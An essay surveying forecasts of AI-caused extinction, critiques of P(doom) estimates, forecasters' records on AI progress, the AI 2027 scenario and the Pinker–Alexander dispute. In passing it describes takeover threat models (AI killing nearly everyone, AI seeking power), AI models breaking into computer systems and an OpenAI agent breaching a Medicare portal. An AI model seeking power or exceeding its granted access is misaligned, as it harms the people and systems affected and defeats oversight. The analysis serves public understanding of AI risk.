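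From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which tried to get better estimates by having forecasters argue with each other. The 169 participants forecast a range of disasters. About half were specialists and half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of short-term prediction. Hadshar describes four stages of deliberation, with prizes for persuading others as well as for accuracy. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

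The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Months of discussion changed few minds. *The Extinction Tournament*, on Scott Alexander's blog, explains that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill was supposed to produce a shared answer but didn't.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The organizers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so this gap is no guide to opinion in general. It does suggest that the disagreement can persist through two months of careful discussion.

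The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, began with 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, and questions them roughly every month. In May and June 2026, panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two possible futures, one in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030 and another in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

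| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Hubinger's estimate is far above even the lower row. He was describing a narrower event, the death of everyone, over a shorter period, so different definitions can't explain the gap. But the panel's question leaves out a peaceful takeover, so a panellist could expect people to lose all power and still answer 0%.

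In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began collecting forecasts from AI models as well. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that these forecasts put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Each model searches the web and repeats its forecast every week (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). Because the models can find people's published estimates online, their forecasts are hardly independent evidence.

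### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case against relying on such estimates. They don't object to forecasting as research, but they argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes those people a reason they could accept, and that someone else's hunch doesn't qualify.

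Their basic objection is that forecasts of AI catastrophe have no past cases or precise model to draw on. Forecasts of asteroid strikes have both, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often much larger ones occur. For AI, forecasters have only personal judgement. The specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament explained their figures with the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

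Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record, which might otherwise be a reason to trust their judgement, reveals almost nothing about how well they forecast rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the true odds of some disaster are one in a million, she says 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her forecasts differ from her colleague's in about one case in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point, so their average scores are almost identical. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell which of them was better.

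A test made up only of rare events could detect such exaggeration. They conclude that nobody ever could, but their calculation mixes rare events with ordinary ones. If she gave 1% to 300 unrelated events and that figure were right, about three should happen, and the chance of none happening would be less than 5%. A run of 300 with none would therefore be good evidence that her figures were too high. But even an excellent record on dam failures and coups would be weak evidence that she was right about human extinction from AI, which resembles neither.

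Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. People also interpret the figures differently. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%.

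Steven Pinker made a similar complaint about precise-sounding odds in his November reply to Alexander. He pointed out that a one-in-five to one-in-three chance of human extinction is higher than the chance a betting market gave Marco Rubio of winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The comparison is useful because traders who misjudge Rubio's chances will lose money by a known date, whereas nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction.

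The usual reply is that people who refuse to name a probability still rely on one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety measure costs $10 billion a year and would halve the yearly chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion. The measure is worth paying for if that chance is above one in 5,000. A government that turns it down is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no official has written down a number. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response by an employee of the forecasting website Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let everyone track who turns out to be right.

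Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help whether or not the danger is real. That supports stronger computer security, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to pause AI development, because the government must either impose the burden of a pause or accept the danger of going without one. They also say that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk. As a reader rightly commented under the essay, people who distrust every estimate of the danger can't be confident in that claim either. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against treating 10% as a measurement, but it gives no reason to think that the true figure is small.

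Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking for more than one number. He gives the example of a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and at most four do. Lohn calls the lower figure, 1/6, "belief" and the higher one, 4/6, "plausibility", and the gap between them is ignorance. A single estimate doesn't show that gap. An expert who gives 25% might be fairly sure that catastrophe is unlikely, with 25% certainty that it will happen and 75% that it won't. Another might give the same figure with almost no evidence, with 0.1% certainty that it will happen, 0.3% that it won't, and ignorance about the rest.

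Lohn's method makes it easier to see what people disagree about. It is less helpful for making decisions, because an official who learns that catastrophe is 0.1% certain and 99.7% plausible still has to choose whether to pay for the safety measure.

### How well people predicted AI's progress

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to check, and critics of the pessimists have done badly at them. In his October letter, Alexander reviews Pinker's doubts about AI progress, which began in 2019. In 2022 both men joined a debate over why language models failed at simple problems, such as counting the trophies on a table after someone adds one. Alexander said bigger models would stop making such mistakes. Pinker guessed they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem. In 2023 Pinker remarked that AI still couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening had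 been alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

Alexander chose these examples to embarrass an opponent, and Pinker gave no probabilities, so nobody can score them exactly. But AI did get much better each time Pinker doubted that it would.

Professional forecasters also expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in the summer of 2025. On the Brier scale, where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst, the superforecasters scored 0.95 on that question and the experts 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

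In the spring of 2026, members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

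Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey made a larger error. They expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. An OpenAI model solved one of these, Navier–Stokes, about three years later.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had done better but still expected it to be slower than it was. Todd had also underestimated it, in an article that led readers to accuse him of believing the industry's hype. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. What they promised within six months usually took between six and 18 months. Their financial interest in AI is a good reason to doubt them, but their forecasts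 were no worse than everyone else's.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people also looks likely to fail. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI systems now equal or beat the best humans at ordinary forecasting questions. The prediction could still be true if AI only equals them, but a small further improvement could make it false.

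### The dates in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was named for the year its authors then thought most likely for a leap in AI's abilities. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the chances were even, were somewhat later. The most likely year often comes before the median in such forecasts, because the event could come decades later than expected but only a few years earlier. In November 2026, straight after discussing the chance of extinction, Pinker noted that 2027 was six weeks away. But 2027 was the date for the leap, and in the story most people die in 2030.

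The forecasts have since moved in both directions. Safety researchers' dates moved slightly later in 2025, and in July 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. On 10 November the AI Futures Project moved its forecast sharply earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported a unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. The main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

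Forecasters ought to respond to new evidence, so frequent revision is a fault only if they keep moving the date whenever it comes close and never accept that a forecast has failed. The November update makes this easy to check, because it gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Everyone should know by the end of 2027 whether that has happened.

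The scenario can already be roughly compared with events. METR's findings imply a speedup of 1.5 to 2 times for Anthropic in October, which falls between the scenario's figures for early 2026 and early 2027. The comparison is rough because the scenario describes progress on algorithms, while METR measured the models' abilities. Even so, events have followed the scenario's schedule much more closely than its critics expected.

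### From capabilities to extinction

Kokotajlo had made an even longer forecast in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the following five years. Nardo (2026) finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that most of the forecast's technical claims were correct. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, and then agents. Most of his claims about politics and culture were wrong. Nardo thinks politics and the economy will increasingly determine what happens with AI, so the forecasters with the best records are moving into subjects they have predicted less well.

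Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company. They carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want, but gave little thought to whether people would buy it as mainframes or as laptops and game consoles. Their forecast of the total could have been exactly right and still not have helped the company.

A correct forecast of AI's abilities mainly supports the first step of Carlsmith's calculation. If that step were certain instead of 65% likely, his estimate would rise from 5% to about 8%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether developers can make AI safe and whether people respond to accidents, and having foreseen a chatbot in 2021 is weak evidence about either. AI's abilities grew faster than expected, for example, but they did not cause the disaster that many people had predicted before the 2024 elections.

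A forecaster's record on capabilities still matters. The institute's panel put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times as high if progress was rapid, mainly because governments and companies would have less time to adapt. Superforecasters who gave 0.38% in 2022 expected slower progress than occurred. If they agree that faster progress adds to the danger, they should now give a higher figure, although that mistake doesn't establish how much higher.

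### Predictions that could be scored

Nobody will be able to mark an extinction forecast that comes true, and each year without extinction is only slight evidence against a forecast of 10% over a decade. Smaller events are more useful. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about several, and gives these answers for the median expert:

| Event | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 | $25 billion if AI progress is slow, $31 billion if it is rapid |
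| The US, UK or EU restricts the first release of an AI system on safety grounds | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 |
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% by 2050 |
| Two of the eight largest democratic economies become authoritarian | About 25% by 2040 if AI progress is rapid |

Panellists thought that if the deadly or costly event happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance it would come by 2031. Together, these answers imply about a 15% chance of such an event in the next five years, which is soon enough for today's forecasters to learn from it.

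Such questions need careful wording. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This resembles the event in the second row but didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models. A precise question can still measure the wrong thing. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, to which forecasters gave a 96% probability. The test was a set of graduate examinations, which AI can pass without being able to do a graduate's job.

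Forecasters can't simply extrapolate from today's AI accidents to extinction. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, AI has killed too few people to reveal a trend, and any trend would describe current systems, not the future ones people fear. Events short of extinction are more informative when they match a step in the argument. Carlsmith's fourth step, for example, is that AI systems people have chosen to use do a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. If that happened, the chance of an existential catastrophe would rise from 5% to 38% under his original estimates.

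Even with the same evidence, the two groups may take a long time to agree. For the sceptics in the 2023 experiment to raise their estimate from 0.12% to the worried group's 20%, they would need to see something about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. No single incident of 2026 comes close. Three independent observations, each six times as likely in the dangerous world, would be enough. Both groups could write down in advance which observations they would accept.

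## How the two sides argue and what doom talk does to audiences

### A duel that turned into letters

The quarrel between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander began on 20 September 2026, when Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and offered to debate him anywhere, at any time, with an audience vote and money at stake. Alexander had never debated in public before.

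Pinker declined six days later, saying he would "delope", or fire into the ground to end the duel. He thought formal debates force a complicated question into two sides, reward clever put-downs and depend on who happens to be in the audience. Malcolm Gladwell had opened the only such debate Pinker had taken part in by calling his hair effeminate. Pinker also asked why anyone should bet on persuading an audience when they could bet on checkable predictions. This was his best reason, because an audience vote would have revealed very little about AI.

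The dare came out of Alexander's complaint about ridicule. He accused Pinker of making or spreading claims that pessimists fear AI only because they are male and that nobody should trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker apologized for any unintended offence and said he had never called Alexander names. He still considered most of the scenarios preposterous, and argued that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. That distinction is sound, but explaining a belief by the believer's sex is a remark about the person, and Pinker's own line about "alpha-male psychology" comes close to doing this.

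In October Alexander agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth, and said he had not proposed one for that purpose. He thought Pinker's writing on AI had been "dishonorable", and wanted to read it back to him on a stage and ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence. He then quoted and answered Pinker's arguments one at a time. Pinker used the taunt as the heading for the first part of his November reply, directly above the passage from *AI 2027* in which AI kills nearly everyone.

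The letters were better than a debate would have been, because each man quoted what he was answering and readers could check whether the answer was fair. They also got longer. Quillette, which published both of Pinker's letters, estimates that the first takes eight minutes to read and the second 52. Robbins took half a point off Pinker's score for needing fifty pages. Four days after the second letter, Pinker was the guest on a podcast, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). A podcast probably suits more people than a 52-minute essay, but this one lets them hear only one of the two men.

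### What they disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found that differences in values play a fairly small part in this bitter dispute. They studied what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American interview show, said about AI in 493 episodes between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third model combined their answers. This produced 1,943 conclusions, including 209 about existential risk.

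The models then paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one and looked for contradictory premises. They labeled a contradiction a "root" if it would remain after the others were settled. The two columns below would match if people disagreed equally about everything they mentioned.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
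| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun thinks the danger is manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. Definitions account for a small part of the wider disagreement.

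Only 26% of the opposing pairs of arguments about AI companions actually contradicted each other, compared with 82% of those about existential risk. For example, an optimist who says that chatbots relieve loneliness and a pessimist who says that human company is better can both be right.

These results are encouraging because evidence can, at least in principle, settle a dispute about causes. But they describe the reasons that one show's guests gave in public, which may not be why they hold their views. Speakers also left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, which is good evidence that the models extracted arguments accurately but weaker evidence that they identified the right root of each disagreement. Identifying the root may not lead to agreement either. The worried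 and sceptical forecasters who spent two months on the question in 2023 also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and they hardly changed their views.

In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans studied how people talk about AI more generally. They interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and used software to sort millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts by topic. They found three recurring debates: whether AI is something engineers design or something that emerges from huge amounts of computing, whether it is a tool or a kind of mind, and whether to speed it up or slow it down. Koçak and colleagues found that the first debate is also central to the argument about extinction. Optimists tend to describe AI as a designed product without drives of its own, while pessimists tend to describe it as a process whose results its makers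 can't foresee.

Anthis and colleagues think people rely on such ready-made frames partly because the news moves too fast to follow, which makes a nuanced position hard to communicate. Their data end in 2024, so they can't show how events in autumn 2026 affected these frames.

An earlier essay, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), described a split between people who work on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who try to prevent uncontrollable AI. Those working on present harms complained that the other group had more money and dismissed their expertise. The other group complained that they were met with insults, such as having their concerns called a fetish. Some of the hostility came from the way visitors from the alignment field behaved at AI ethics conferences. They asked people directly why they dismissed the danger of rogue AI, which they may have considered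 ordinary curiosity but which made their hosts feel interrogated.

The essay argues that the two groups differ mainly in how likely they think uncontrollable AI is, and that both distrust AI companies and want more accountability. Its evidence is anecdotal, and it withholds some references to protect individuals, which suggests the subject was already tense. The main concern was that people would split into two hostile camps, as they did over climate change and Covid-19.

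### Four habits both sides share

Much of the public argument misses the point if the two sides disagree mainly about causes and forecasts. For example, they often question each other's motives. After Coxon resigned, some accounts on X accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign, either for left-wing causes or for OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston (2026) replied in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were promoting these attacks for reasons of their own, but conceded that the groups warning about AI are well funded too. Both sides therefore have funders, and identifying them doesn't help readers judge whether AI is dangerous.

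Both sides also compare their opponents to a religion. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, by the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026), tells the history of Eliezer Yudkowsky's followers under headings such as "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, by the writer Rebecca Solnit (2026), applies the comparison to the AI industry, with a subtitle about "the worshippers of machines". Duncan raises the subject because former members of Yudkowsky's community are now asking the public to trust them about AI. However, a community that behaves like a sect can still be right about a technical question.

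Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes a more careful version of the comparison. It places fear of AI in a long line of predicted technological apocalypses that never came, and suggests that something other than evidence keeps producing such predictions. It also accepts that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning. A record of failed extinction predictions is weaker evidence than it seems, because no one would survive to record a correct one.

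The third habit is arguing from worst-case scenarios. The pessimists' best-known one is the ending of *AI 2027* that Pinker quoted. On the other side, Donald Trump warned the United Nations on 22 September against a "globalist scheme of control" for AI (quoted in Merchant, 2026, *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*). A worst case helps people work out what a safeguard has to withstand, but it misleads when they treat it as the only thing their opponents expect or want. The slowdown in *AI 2040*, for instance, is an agreement in which each government regulates its own companies.

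The fourth is to claim that the outcome is inevitable. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, which physics rules out. He argues that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs for a hundred years. That is a good reason to expect trouble, but it isn't a law of nature. On the other side, LeCun says that every technological breakthrough in history has led to countermeasures, but this is reassuring only if people can still build them after the first serious failure.

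### Disagreements within the camps

Pessimists disagree sharply about what to do. In the autumn of 2026 many of them argued over an approach that Alexander named SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He defines it as the view that companies that take alignment seriously must stop building frontier AI even if their rivals carry on, that employees of those companies should quit even if they work on safety, and that countries should restrict AI without waiting for China.

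Alexander opposes this. He agrees that a global pause would be best but thinks it probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of surviving depends on how well things go without one. They would go better if the leading companies cared about alignment, and SURA would take the people who care most out of those companies.

In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this Alexander's strongest point, but answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also thinks resignations obviously raise the alarm. He says he and Alexander differ less in practice than it seems, since Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause.

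Alexander and Mowshowitz disagree about whether a wave of resignations would do damage inside the companies. Suppose the chance of a global pause is 10%, and humanity's chance of survival is 85% with a pause and 50% without one, or 53.5% overall. If the resignations raised the chance of a pause to 15%, they would be worthwhile only if they lowered the chance of survival without a pause by less than about two percentage points. These numbers are invented, apart from the 85%, which follows from Kokotajlo's estimate for his own plan. On such numbers, Alexander would need to show only a small amount of damage. Mowshowitz doubts there would be any, and expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even without a pause. Nobody has good evidence about this, because only a few people have resigned so publicly.

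People on opposite sides of the debate can unite against a company. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 statement on extinction, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, according to The Next Web's report *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

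Pinker signed five days before he published his long reply to Alexander. Max Tegmark, who helped lead the 2023 campaign for a pause, also signed. A pessimist can sign because they think Anthropic is building something dangerous, and an accelerationist because they think its warnings might bring regulation. The list is therefore evidence of how widely people distrust Anthropic, but very little evidence of how many of them expect extinction.

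### How politicians took up the language

Six days after Coxon resigned, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press report *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. In his speech to the United Nations the following week, he announced that artificial intelligence would officially be called "Super Intelligence". Merchant guesses that "artificial" sounded like "fake" to Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the new term but did not change the legal definition. The same day, Trump and AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments.

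By early November, Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. So far he has accepted guardrails that companies agree to, which is a real change from "hoax" but much less than most pessimists want. It is also hard to attribute the change to talk of extinction, because AI models had been breaking into real computer systems that summer, and that may have influenced him instead.

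The new name makes the argument harder to follow. Pessimists use "superintelligence" for a system that nobody has built yet, but an American official may now use it for software that sorts mail, so a promise to control "super intelligence" could refer to either.

On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders adopted the pessimists' interpretation as well as their demands. In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and in early December he called AI a "national emergency", as Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Johnston says the opposite message, that AI safety is a front for big companies, has also influenced several politicians and the White House. If support for restrictions becomes a mark of party loyalty, people who now disagree about forecasts may stop caring how the forecasts turn out, a risk Koçak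 and colleagues also warn of.

### Does talk of doom paralyse or mobilise?

According to the subtitle of Pinker's September letter, "doomerism may be counterproductive". He had made a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now*, citing a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked grim and so "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* similarly describes people with a high P(doom) who see no point in having children or planning far ahead.

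The survey is weak evidence that warnings about AI stop people from acting. Its questions were about the world in general, and it was conducted years before ChatGPT. Gloomy people may also expect the worst and withdraw from public life without one causing the other. And people can look after their families and still vote for regulation. AI researchers, at least, don't seem to have given up. In the 2024 survey that Alexander used to show how many of them take extinction seriously, 72% also said that research on AI safety should have higher priority.

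The journalist Brian Merchant does not believe AI will kill everyone, and wants people to worry about the companies that use it for surveillance and to replace workers. But in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), he suggested on 12 September that fear of extinction could strengthen the movement against those companies. Twelve days later he was less hopeful, writing that the extinction story was winning and that it left OpenAI and Anthropic "poised for maximal profit".

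Both effects are possible at once. Solnit noticed from the response to Coxon's warning that many people distrust everyone in the industry, and some even took the warning for a publicity stunt. That distrust could draw people to Merchant's movement even if they never believed the claims about extinction. But most Americans already opposed data centres near their homes before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have started the opposition, and nobody has measured how much it added.

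AI companies also hear doom talk, and Korman (2026) argues that their fixation on a coming "machine god" makes ordinary dangers worse. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* cites an OpenAI agent that breached a Medicare portal. A company focused only on superintelligence could neglect basic security, but the two concerns often call for the same work. A developer who fears that a model will escape has good reason to restrict its internet access, which would also help prevent breaches like the one Korman cites.

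The closest thing to an experiment on live audiences was a March 2026 event at Harvard, where Nate Soares argued that AI threatens humanity with extinction and then answered questions and objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's answers before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming AI development went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

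| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The event clearly didn't make people give up, at least not by the time they left. Newcomers changed their views most, which may mean either that the argument is persuasive or that they had not yet heard the replies to it. The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to mean much. There was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk. The study also measured opinions, and people can agree that something should be a priority without acting on it.

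National polls have the same limitation. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed when they answered the same question in 2024. Neither result shows whether the people who agreed would vote differently or give up anything.

Surveys about regulation come a little closer. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a nationally representative 2023 survey of Americans to study how perceived risk and trust relate to support for weaker and stronger rules. Even a close link between fear and support would not show which came first, since someone who already distrusts big companies may both fear AI and want to regulate it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) begins by asking people how far they see AI as an opportunity or a risk, how predictable its effects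 are, whether it needs regulation and whether countries should cooperate. Those questions measure general unease and don't mention extinction.

The evidence therefore leans slightly against the idea that warnings paralyze people, but it is thin and comes almost entirely from what people say within minutes of getting a warning. A better test would show randomly chosen groups a warning about extinction, a warning about jobs or no warning, then count how many people signed a real petition or wrote to a legislator. Hackenburg and colleagues counted petition signatures this way after chatbot conversations. The count would have to continue for months, since the public alarm of 2023 had faded by early 2026.
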